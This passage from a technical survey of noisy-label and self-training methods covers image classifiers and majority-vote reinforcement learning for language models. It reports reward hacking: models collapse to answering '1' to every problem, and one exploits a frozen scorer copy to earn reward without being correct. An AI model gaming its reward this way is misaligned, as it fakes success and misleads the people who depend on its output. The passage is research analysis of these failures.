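which is the number of rises minus the number of falls. For confidences of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so $S = 4$. That isn't enough for the method to rule out chance with only four epochs, but a similar pattern over 30 epochs would be.

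When the network's confidence in a class other than the given label clearly rises, the method temporarily leaves that class out of the photograph's loss. For example, a photograph of a plane over the sea might be labelled "ship" while confidence in "plane" is rising. Ordinary training would push the score for "plane" back down because the label is "ship". With "plane" left out, its score can keep rising until the network predicts it. If confidence in that class later falls, the method returns it to the loss.

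The method also balances the classes, much like the distribution alignment that Sohn and colleagues tested. In one artificial dataset, 48% of the ships were labelled "deer", and small-loss selection kept just over 500 correctly labelled ships. Balancing raised this to more than 2,000.

The overall gains are modest. When added to an existing selection method called DIST, the two parts raised accuracy with human labels from 86.4% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.0% to 63.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, balancing alone accounted for 2.3 points of the 2.7-point gain.

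In the supplement to *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, the trend test identified true classes very well under random and instance-dependent noise. It did somewhat worse when the wrong label was a similar class, such as "cat" for a dog, and its performance declined towards the end of training. Pan, Wei and Xie say they know of no method that completely stops a network from memorising such labels.

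All three methods depend on the network disagreeing with the wrong label at some stage. Late Stopping needs the network to go a while without predicting the label, Early Cutting needs it to confidently predict a different class later on, and the trend test needs growing support for another class. If a plane is labeled "ship" and the network predicts "ship" from the first epoch to the last, with no growing support for another class, none of them will find the error.

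### When small loss and high confidence are the same thing

These experiments all use labels from outside the network, so any conclusions about self-training are inferences from them. A model's loss on a hard pseudo-label it has just assigned is minus the log of its confidence. For such labels, small-loss selection is therefore the same as confidence selection, because a loss below $\tau$ means a confidence above $e^{-\tau}$.

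Suppose the model labels a plane over the sea as a ship with 95% confidence. The loss on this wrong label is about 0.05, the same as on a real ship that the model recognises with 95% confidence, so a small-loss filter keeps both. The loss on a label the model generates is low whenever the model is confident, even if the label is wrong. With ten classes, this loss is at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and reaches that only when the model gives every class the same probability.

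Early Cutting removes nothing in this situation. Its first condition selects the 10% of labels with the highest loss, which are now the 10% with the lowest confidence, and its second selects the 20% with the highest confidence, so no label can meet both. If the student starts with the teacher's weights, it already predicts every label before training begins, so Late Stopping cannot order the labels by when the student learns them.

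Soft pseudo-labels have the same problem. If the target equals the model's current output, the loss is the entropy of that output, which measures only how certain the model is.

Finding a confident error requires checking the label against a different prediction from the one that produced it, such as one from a later version of the model. If the later version gives "plane" 97% and "ship" 2%, the old "ship" label has a loss of 3.9 and stands out. But training on that label makes the model more likely to predict "ship", so this check works better on labels that the model hasn't trained on. Even then, the model can learn the same mistake from similar photographs.

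Another option is to compute the loss on a different view of the photograph, as FixMatch does with a heavily distorted copy. If the distortion blanks out much of the sea and the probability of "ship" drops to 30%, the loss rises to 1.2. This helps only when the distortion changes the feature that caused the mistake.

A second model can also check the labels, but it should have learned from different data or use different features, because two networks of the same design that learn from the same photographs are likely to pick up the same shortcut. A network trained on planes over both land and sea could flag the ship label as wrong, while a copy of the first network with new starting weights probably wouldn't.

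## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model may reach several answers if it attempts the same maths problem 32 times. Majority-vote training treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the solutions that reached it, so it needs no answer key. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that majority-vote training at first raised a model's accuracy about as fast as training on the true answers. On one large set of problems, accuracy then collapsed, and the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

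### The training loop

Two groups published nearly the same method in 2025, one as Self-Rewarded Training and the other as test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL. In Shafayat and colleagues' version, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 16 problems.
2. Have the current model write 32 solutions to each, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label. Solutions without a readable answer don't vote.
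4. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in the majority answer, and 0 to the rest.
5. Update the model once, so that the rewarded solutions become more likely.

The next step uses new problems and the updated model. The teacher and the student are therefore the same network, as in Lee's method for images, and the labels change as the network does. Unlike Lee's network, this one is never trained on true labels.

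Step 5 is reinforcement learning, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions match the majority. The reward for each of these 20 is $1 - 19/31 \approx 0.39$ above the average for the other 31, and the reward for each of the remaining 12 is $20/31 \approx 0.65$ below the average for the other 31. Training makes the 20 more likely and the 12 less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 32 solutions agree, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

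Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems works the same way, except that a program compares each answer with an answer key. This standard method already samples 16 to 64 solutions per problem, so taking a vote adds almost no computation.

TTRL usually trains a model on the same questions it is later tested on. Training never uses the true answers, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense, but a good TTRL score may not carry over to new questions.

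### Fifteen votes on a question with two answers

Voting helps when the model's wrong answers split the vote, and it fails when the model favours one wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this using questions with only two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample is right. If $p$ is above one half, the model favours the right answer. The chance that a vote of $m$ samples goes against the answer the model favours is at most

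$$e^{-2m\,(p - 1/2)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, whichever answer the model gives most often. More votes therefore make the majority more likely to be right if $p$ is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if $p$ is below it.

How strongly the model learns from a vote also depends on $p$. Write the odds of the right answer as $p/(1-p) = e^z$. If the majority is right, the expected reward of a new sample is $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. If the majority is wrong, the slope is $-p(1-p)$. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of the reward. Let $M$ be the probability that the majority is right. Training then pushes the model towards the right answer by an average of

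$$p(1-p)\,(2M - 1)$$

if it scores fresh samples against the vote. With 15 votes, this gives:

| Accuracy per sample | Majority is right | Reward variance | Average push towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.21 | +0.19 |
| 60% | 79% | 0.24 | +0.14 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40% | 21% | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 0.09 | −0.09 |

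At 90% accuracy the label is almost certainly right, but the samples already agree so much that the model learns little. At 60% the variance is much higher, at 0.24, and about one label in five is wrong. At 40% the variance is the same, so the model learns just as fast as at 60%, but mostly from wrong labels. Of the accuracies in the table, 70% gives the most useful training. A rule that keeps only the easiest problems therefore makes labels more reliable but reduces how much the model learns.

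Raising the number of votes to 63 makes the majority right about 95% of the time when each vote has a 60% chance of being right, and about 5% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

Errors also reinforce themselves. If training on wrong labels lowers the accuracy on a question from 40% to 30%, the chance that the next vote is right falls from 21% to 5%. At 20% accuracy, the chance is 0.4%. If accuracy on a question starts at 60%, it usually rises, and the question's labels get better.

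Agreement can't distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. A question with 60% accuracy and one with 40% accuracy both produce splits of around nine to six, and a question the model gets wrong 90% of the time looks as easy as one it gets right 90% of the time. A classifier makes a similar error when it confidently labels planes over the sea as ships.

Most maths problems have many possible answers, so a model's wrong votes can be split among them. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 5% of the votes, so the right answer wins. But if the errors all share one cause, such as a misread condition in the problem, a single wrong answer gets 60% of the votes and wins.

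### Collapse into one answer

Shafayat and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with seven billion parameters. They trained separate copies on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the standard MATH collection, 919 from past AIME competitions in America, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set drawn mostly from a competition-training website. They tested on other competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts per problem.

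On MATH and AIME, majority-vote training matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy on all three sets. These gains were on new problems, so the model hadn't merely settled on answers to the training questions.

On DAPO, accuracy rose at about the usual rate for 400 to 600 steps, to around 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Each step used 16 problems, so accuracy peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had finished one pass through the set. Training on true answers kept improving the model slowly beyond this point.

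The training reward jumped just as true accuracy fell, because the model's answers agreed with each other more often. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1".

This is a perfect solution to the problem that the reward poses. The average reward on a question is the share of samples that match the majority, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the samples agree:

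| What the model does | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer in 60% of samples on every problem | 0.6 | 60% |
| Always solves every problem correctly | 1.0 | 100% |
| Always gives the same wrong answer to each problem | 1.0 | 0% |
| Answers "1" to everything | 1.0 | The share of problems whose answer is 1 |

Always answering "1" gets the same reward as solving every problem, but is far easier to learn. It is also rewarded on problems the model has never seen. Once the model answers "1" slightly more often than anything else on many problems, "1" starts to win the vote on those problems, and each win makes the model more likely to answer "1" on the rest.

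The reward included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the penalty was too weak to prevent this. The model's distance from the original rose sharply at the same moment as the reward.

A second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, showed a broadly similar pattern, with stable training on MATH, mixed results on AIME and collapse on DAPO. The smaller model also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. Shafayat and colleagues think harder problems cause collapse sooner because the model can raise its agreement more easily by no longer trying to solve them than by learning to solve them. The order of collapse fits this explanation, but DAPO and MATH also differ in ways other than difficulty.

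### Early stopping and frozen labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, which requires some true answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and measured accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on all the other test sets, so stopping there kept almost all the gain. Here a small number of true labels, which the model never trains on, is enough to avoid the collapse but doesn't help the model improve further.

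The second remedy is to freeze the labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and trained against them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as high as with labels that changed at every step.

Freezing the labels removes the reward for giving every problem the same answer. If the stored labels for two problems are 42 and 7, answering "1" gets no reward on either. To get the full reward, the model has to reproduce the original majority answer to each problem, which it can do only by reading the problem.

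Wrong labels stay wrong under this scheme, and the model may still learn them. But the labels no longer change as the model trains, so an error can't gain votes from one step to the next. The result also casts doubt on the main argument for updating the labels, that a better model should produce better labels. Any such benefit was too small to show up in these runs.

### Training on the easiest third

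For the third remedy, Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO. They measured a problem's ease in two ways, each using 32 solutions from the original model. They used the share of solutions that were correct and, separately, the share that agreed with the majority answer. Only the first measure requires the answer key.

Neither version collapsed during three passes through the smaller set, which contains a third of the problems. Those passes take about 1,090 steps, well past the point where training on the full set had collapsed. Accuracy roughly matched that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. The same subsets also kept Qwen3-14B-Base from collapsing, although the easy problems had been identified from the smaller model's results.

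This is an excellent result for a rule that needs no labels, but it has at least three possible explanations. The labels on easy problems are probably more accurate. The model may also have learned too little from the easy problems to go wrong. Finally, the reward quickly approached 1 and then settled around 0.9, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a reward this high gave too weak a signal for the model to learn the constant answer. In the two-answer example, the reward variance at 90% agreement is 0.09, less than half its value at 60%.

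The third possibility is that the smaller number of problems helped. Shafayat and colleagues didn't train on a random third of DAPO for comparison, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the problems being easy. They suggest elsewhere that training is more stable on small sets. When they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem. After that, the rewards no longer differed between solutions, so further training changed almost nothing and accuracy stayed high.

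They also note that the model could still collapse on the easy problems with longer training. The constant answer earns the full reward on those problems too, so selecting them delays the collapse without removing its cause.

Shafayat and colleagues train only on the easiest third of the problems, which is selection, though they call it a curriculum. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning the easy problems first would make the model's labels on the hard ones more accurate.

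### Easy puzzles before hard ones

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, ran a test in which hard problems follow easy ones. They used logic puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Adding people makes a puzzle harder, so the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on any model's confidence.

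The labels here come from the model's own judgements of its solutions, not from a vote on the answer. The model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, writes several solutions and judges each one several times. A solution counts as good if the share of favourable judgements reaches a threshold such as 60%, and as bad if the share of unfavourable ones does. Qi and colleagues discard the rest and train the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

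The easy puzzles had two or three people and the hard ones four or five. These are the average accuracies on test puzzles with two to eight people. For the model's own labels, each figure is the best result among several thresholds:

| Training | Model's own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Easy puzzles, one round | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Easy and hard mixed, one round | 41.1% | 48.8% |
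| Easy puzzles, then hard ones | 44.8% | 53.3% |

With the model's own labels, easy-first training beat the mixture by 3.7 points. The gain was between 3 and 4 points at every difficulty level, including puzzles harder than any in training. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy was 10.3% before training, 16.7% with the mixture and 20.6% with easy-first training.

Qi and colleagues suggest that starting with simple puzzles makes the model's early judgements more reliable. But easy-first training also beat the mixture by 4.5 points with true labels, so the gain need not come from better labels.

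Much of the easy-first model's 3.7-point lead over the mixed model may not come from the order of the puzzles. The easy-first model had two rounds of training, with new solutions and judgements in the second, while the mixed model had one. Two rounds on the easy puzzles alone gave 43.3%, which accounts for 2.2 of the 3.7 points. The remaining 1.5 points are smaller than the typical spread between repeated tests, about 2 points.

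Moving on to harder puzzles also made no measurable difference when the second round used true labels. After a first round on its own labels, the model reached 53.3% if the second round used hard puzzles and 53.2% if it used easy ones again. A mixed model with two rounds would be the fairest comparison, but the published results don't include one.

Slight evidence suggests that the model's own labels are worse on the hard puzzles. Adding hard puzzles to a single round raised accuracy by 2.2 points with true labels, but by only 0.4 with the model's own. At a threshold of 60%, adding them lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 36.9%. This supports leaving hard puzzles out of the first round, but doesn't help much in deciding whether to add them later.

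The judgements were generally poor. Qi and colleagues tested the untrained model on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, and it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones. Training with labels only slightly better than chance still raised accuracy by about ten points.

### Wrong majorities on hard problems

Majority voting gives the wrong label most often on hard problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured how often the majority was wrong on three sets of maths problems and found that the error rate rose sharply with difficulty. When a frequent wrong answer wins the vote, correct solutions get no reward and the wrong answer becomes more frequent, which they call false-popular mode collapse.

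They also give accuracy by difficulty for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, trained by TTRL on the 500 test problems of the MATH collection:

| Difficulty level | Before training | After TTRL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 69.1 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 55.0 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 48.7 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 37.2 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 24.7 |

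Training pushes the model towards a single answer to each problem, so the third column roughly shows how often that answer is right. The model probably settles on a wrong answer for about one in twenty of the easiest problems and about half of the hardest.

The size of the gains is misleading, though. The untrained model did worse on level 1 than on level 4, so something besides difficulty was lowering its score, perhaps a failure to state its answer in the expected form. When Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on a version of the same model that already follows instructions, its accuracy on these 500 problems rose only from 73.2% to 77.9%. Much of the improvement in the table probably came from recovering skills the model already had. The same may be true of the doubled accuracy that Shafayat and colleagues report, since they too started from a model without instruction training.

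Other evidence suggests that these methods mostly make a model more consistent. Wang and colleagues checked how many of the problems solved by an untrained model's majority vote were also solved by the model after training. On the 500 MATH problems, a Llama model with three billion parameters solved about 90% of them, and the small Qwen maths model solved nearly all. Both also solved some problems the vote had missed, so the original vote isn't a strict limit. Qi and colleagues found that their training raised the accuracy of a single attempt but barely changed how often at least one of 32 attempts was right.

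If a model's majority is nearly always wrong, becoming more consistent is no use. Wang and colleagues trained five models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025:

| Model (instruction-trained version) | Before training | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.0% | 15.2% |

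The two weakest models collapsed, while the two strongest roughly doubled or tripled their accuracy. The middle model scored 3.3%, as it would if it always solved the same one of the 30 problems and always failed the rest.

Wang and colleagues tracked one of the collapses, that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Almost none of its majority answers were right at any point in training, but the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose steadily to nearly 100% while accuracy fell to zero. So a small set of problems doesn't guarantee stability. Shafayat and colleagues' larger maths model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without collapsing, probably because many more of its majority answers were correct at the start.

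Models can collapse even when their starting accuracy isn't low. On a set of 1,351 multiple-choice maths questions, Llama-3.2-3B started at 43.5% and still collapsed, and Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. Multiple-choice questions may be riskier because they offer only a few wrong answers, so errors are less spread out than when the model has to produce a number. It is also easy for a model to learn to give the same letter every time. Wang and colleagues don't test either explanation.

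Wang and colleagues' own method reduces the harm from close votes. It compares preferred solutions with rejected ones, as Qi and colleagues' method does, and makes smaller updates on problems where the samples disagree. It also stores the solutions to a problem once they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote produces a different answer. The method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but it collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models as TTRL did. Wang and colleagues expected this limit, because a method that uses only the votes treats a wrong answer as completely reliable when it gets nearly all of them.

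Wang and colleagues score every method at the end of training rather than at its best point, because collapse is common and a user without true answers wouldn't know when to stop. TTRL collapsed in 3 of their 30 combinations, and a method that rewards confidence directly collapsed in 11. They also cite *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026), which documents further failures and collapses in this kind of training.

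### True labels and outside checks

Qi and colleagues' puzzles give some idea of when true labels are most useful. These are the accuracies after two rounds of training, the first on easy puzzles and the second on hard ones:

| Labels in the first round | Labels in the second round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | 44.8% |
| True | Model's own | 48.0% |
| Model's own | True | 53.3% |
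| True | True | 53.3% |

On these puzzles, using the model's own labels in the first round did no harm if the second round used true labels. True labels helped less in the first round, because the second round didn't build on them as well. If true labels are available for only one round, it therefore seems better to use them in the second. These runs used true labels for a whole round, so they don't show how much a few dozen would help.

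A program can sometimes take the place of true labels. Liao and colleagues have a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one.

Suppose 30 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 20 give the right one, and 14 are scattered over others. The wrong answer wins an ordinary vote. Now suppose the check passes 2 of the 30 wrong solutions and 8 of the 20 right ones, and each solution that passes counts as five votes. The wrong answer gets $28 + 2 \times 5 = 38$ votes and the right answer gets $12 + 8 \times 5 = 52$, so the right answer becomes the label.

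This raised the small Qwen maths model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8%. It beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test, usually by two to five points. The relative gains were largest on the hardest problems. On the 500 MATH problems, the gain over TTRL rose from 0.2 points at the easiest level to about 2 points at the three hardest.

The effect was much larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two people. TTRL, which trains a model on its own votes, lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong votes are more likely to agree. With a logic solver to check the solutions, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

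The check is imperfect because a language model has to write the program. In the maths experiments, the check was correct for only about 73% of solutions, so Liao and colleagues give extra votes to solutions that pass. This worked better than counting only those solutions.

The independence of the check also matters. When the small maths model wrote the checking programs for its own solutions, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 16.7%, compared with 20.8% when a separate coding model wrote them. The separate model was very weak at these problems itself, so it can't simply have supplied the answers. An even smaller coding model, with half a billion parameters, lowered a weak model's average accuracy from 15.7% with plain TTRL to 14.3%. It often wrote a program that only printed the answer copied from the solution. Such a program always agrees with the solution, so a popular wrong answer passes the check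 and gains even more votes.

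## Why random label errors cancel and shared ones do not

A language model can improve quickly when trained on labels that are mostly wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a model on its own majority votes, only about a third of which were right. After 20 steps, its single-attempt accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems had risen by 24 points, almost as much as with true labels.

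The proposed explanation is that wrong labels on different problems largely cancel when they push the model's parameters in unrelated directions, while correct labels push in a common direction and accumulate. Wrong labels that share a direction also accumulate, and more data doesn't remove their effect. Error coherence is the degree to which wrong labels share a direction.

### One update from many problems

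In each training step, the model writes several solutions to each of $B$ problems. Let $r_{ij}$ be the reward for solution $j$ to problem $i$, and $\bar r_i$ the average reward on that problem. The gradient for the problem is

$$g_i = \sum_j (r_{ij} - \bar r_i)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

where the last factor is the change in the parameters that makes solution $y_{ij}$ more likely. The batch update is the sum $G = \sum_i g_i$, and the model moves along this sum, so every problem affects the model's answers to every other problem.

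Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, and in the first training batch, 76 of the problems they analysed had a wrong majority answer. They estimate that the update from the majority labels still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of these problems. The earlier two-answer calculation, in which a wrong majority always made things worse, considered one question in isolation.

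A wrong label also does less damage than it might, because most of the rewards it produces can still be right. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions give the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, while 2 give the right answer and 10 give other wrong answers. Those 10 solutions correctly get no reward, so 10 of the 16 rewards are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a majority-vote run in which only 37% of the labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

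### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update from true labels and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority votes on the same solutions. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

$\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true update that is missing from the majority-vote update. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the true update, and its relative length, $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{true}}\|$, is the misdirection. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $R = 0.3$, the model moves 60% of the true update's length in the right direction and 30% of that length sideways, so its direction is off by about 27°. Shrinkage alone acts like a lower learning rate and mostly slows training.

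How large $R$ gets depends on how vectors add. If $B$ vectors have typical length $s$ and an average pairwise alignment of $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is

$$B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

An alignment of 0 means the vectors are unrelated on average, and their sum then grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, like a random walk. With any positive alignment, the sum grows roughly in proportion to $B$ once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$. Now let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the problems have wrong majority labels. Write $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ for the size and alignment of the sideways errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ for those of the true gradients. Dividing one sum by the other gives

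$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Take an error rate of 0.3, errors as large as the true gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. With unrelated errors and 256 problems, $R^2 = 0.3/(1 + 255 \times 0.02) \approx 0.049$, so $R \approx 0.22$. Here are the results for other batch sizes, and for errors that share a direction:

| Problems per batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Misdirection, shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.04$) |
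|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

In a small batch, unrelated and shared errors cause about the same misdirection. Making the batch ten times larger removes about two thirds of the misdirection from unrelated errors but almost none of the misdirection from shared errors, which never falls below 0.42 in this comparison. Whether errors are shared can easily matter more than how common they are. In a batch of 2,560, a 40% rate of unrelated errors gives a misdirection of 0.09, while a 10% rate of shared errors gives 0.15.

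On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.007 on those with a wrong one. The majority-vote errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. A plausible reason is that correct solutions to different problems use the same methods, such as checking a case or isolating a variable, while the mistakes behind wrong answers differ from problem to problem.

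### A cosine corrected for noise

The usual measure of whether two updates agree is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. But even two updates from true labels have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different problems, because much of each gradient is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues correct for this by splitting the problems into two halves and computing three cosines:

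- $X$, between the majority-vote update on one half and the true update on the other
- $Y$, between the true updates on the two halves
- $Z$, between the majority-vote updates on the two halves

The noise from the choice of problems lowers all three, and it cancels in the ratio

$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $X$ was only 0.36, but $Y$ was 0.37 and $Z$ was 0.35, so $c$ was about 1.00. Majority voting therefore did as well as anything could on that many problems. On all five models tested, $c$ was between 1.00 and 1.01, and the margins of error included 1. A true cosine can't exceed 1, but $c$ can come out slightly higher because it is a ratio of estimates.

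These figures leave out problems that the model always or never solved, since true labels give no update there. That left 164 of 256 problems on Qwen3-4B-Base. Leaving them out makes majority voting look better, because the majority answer is always wrong when no solution is right. With all 256 problems included, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was still 0.985 (error range 0.94 to 1.07), so the extra errors also seem to be mostly unrelated to each other.

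### Flipping rewards at random and by a shared rule

The clearest evidence that coherence matters comes from an experiment that holds the error rate fixed. Wilson and colleagues took solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 636 problems, scored them with the true answers, and then flipped some of the rewards. In one version, each reward flipped at random. In the other, a rule based on length chose the flips, so that the longest correct solutions lost their reward and the shortest incorrect ones gained it. These are the corrected cosines with the true update:

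| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the expected update without changing its direction. If a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the average reward on the problem removes the constant $\varepsilon$, which leaves the true update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its true length. The same factor appeared in Das and colleagues' theorem on coin-flip labels.

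The length rule rewards short solutions on every problem, so its errors all push the model in the same direction. The errors' alignment was between 0.042 and 0.048, compared with 0.008 for the true gradients. At 31% the cosine is negative, which requires a shrinkage above 1, so the errors cancelled the whole true update and pushed the model slightly backwards. A classifier that learns "blue background means ship" makes the same kind of error, because it applies one false rule to many photographs.

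The outcome depends on the size of the shared error and its direction relative to the true update, as well as on alignment. A learned reward model, which scores solutions by their apparent quality, had errors with an alignment of 0.054 but a cosine of 0.98. A reward for length alone had a lower alignment, 0.014, but a cosine of −0.42.

### From one update to a whole run

All these measurements concern a single update. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps of 256 problems each, and reported results at step 20. These are the changes on the 500 MATH problems, in percentage points:

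| | Majority votes | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Accuracy of the majority over 64 attempts | +2.6 | +9.9 |

Majority accuracy, which scores the model's most common answer, started at 74.7% and reached 77.2% with training on majority votes and 84.5% with training on true labels. Majority votes therefore gave most of the gain that true labels gave in single-attempt accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Doubling the batch to 512 problems in a shorter comparison didn't close the gap, so errors within each update are probably not the main cause.

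The model learned more than to agree with itself, since labels on some problems must have helped it solve others. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), while chance differences between samples would change about 7%.

Errors from different steps can also add up. Over steps 3 to 11, the total majority-vote error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.59. The exponent would have been 0.54 for a random walk with the same step sizes, and it was 0.76 for the true signal. The difference between 0.59 and 0.54 is small but statistically clear, so a little of the error repeats from step to step. Nine steps are far too few to show how the error would grow over a longer run.

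Shafayat and colleagues observed an extreme case of shared error, in which their model collapsed to answering "1" to every problem. Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared error, but their model trained on fewer than 7,000 problems in total, about as many as Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on when its accuracy began to fall. The randomness of the Wilson model's output was also already rising sharply after step 15. Wilson and colleagues' results explain why majority voting works at first, but they can't show how long the errors stay unrelated.

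### Current labels or frozen ones

Wilson and colleagues conclude that labels should come from the current model. At step 20, they relabelled the model's solutions with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These old labels were right on 33% of the problems, compared with 35% for the current model's majority answers. But with the old labels, shrinkage was 37% instead of 2% and misdirection was 0.29 instead of 0.24, so the update was about 25° off course instead of 14°.

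Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that frozen labels made training much more stable without a visible loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the finding of Wilson and colleagues, which concerns a single update rather than a whole run. Wilson and colleagues also tested the old labels on a model that had trained on current votes throughout, and a model trained on the old labels from the start might have fitted them better.

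Current votes therefore look better for a short run with plenty of fresh problems. For a long run, or one that returns to the same problems, I expect the stability of frozen labels to matter more than their weaker updates.

Freezing seems to protect labels better than it protects scores. A model can raise a confidence score in many ways, but it can match a stored answer only by giving that answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that rewarded a model for its confidence. The model learned to exploit a frozen copy of itself used as the scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer updated along with the model stayed stable for 150 steps.

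### Three studies that seem to disagree

Papers published in 2026 reach very different conclusions about how much label noise this kind of training can tolerate.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a claim that a model can learn maths almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. The supposedly wrong answers came from the model itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

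They then cleaned the dataset. A language model listed every valid answer to each problem, a program and a second language model compared these answers with the supposedly wrong labels, and the researchers checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was 9 points lower after training on these labels than after training on true ones, and no better than after rewarding any solution that put its answer in a box.

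The average drop in score across several tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. With 50% wrong labels, five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, failed to recover the lost points. The model earned about 2.5 times as much reward on the wrong labels as on the true ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

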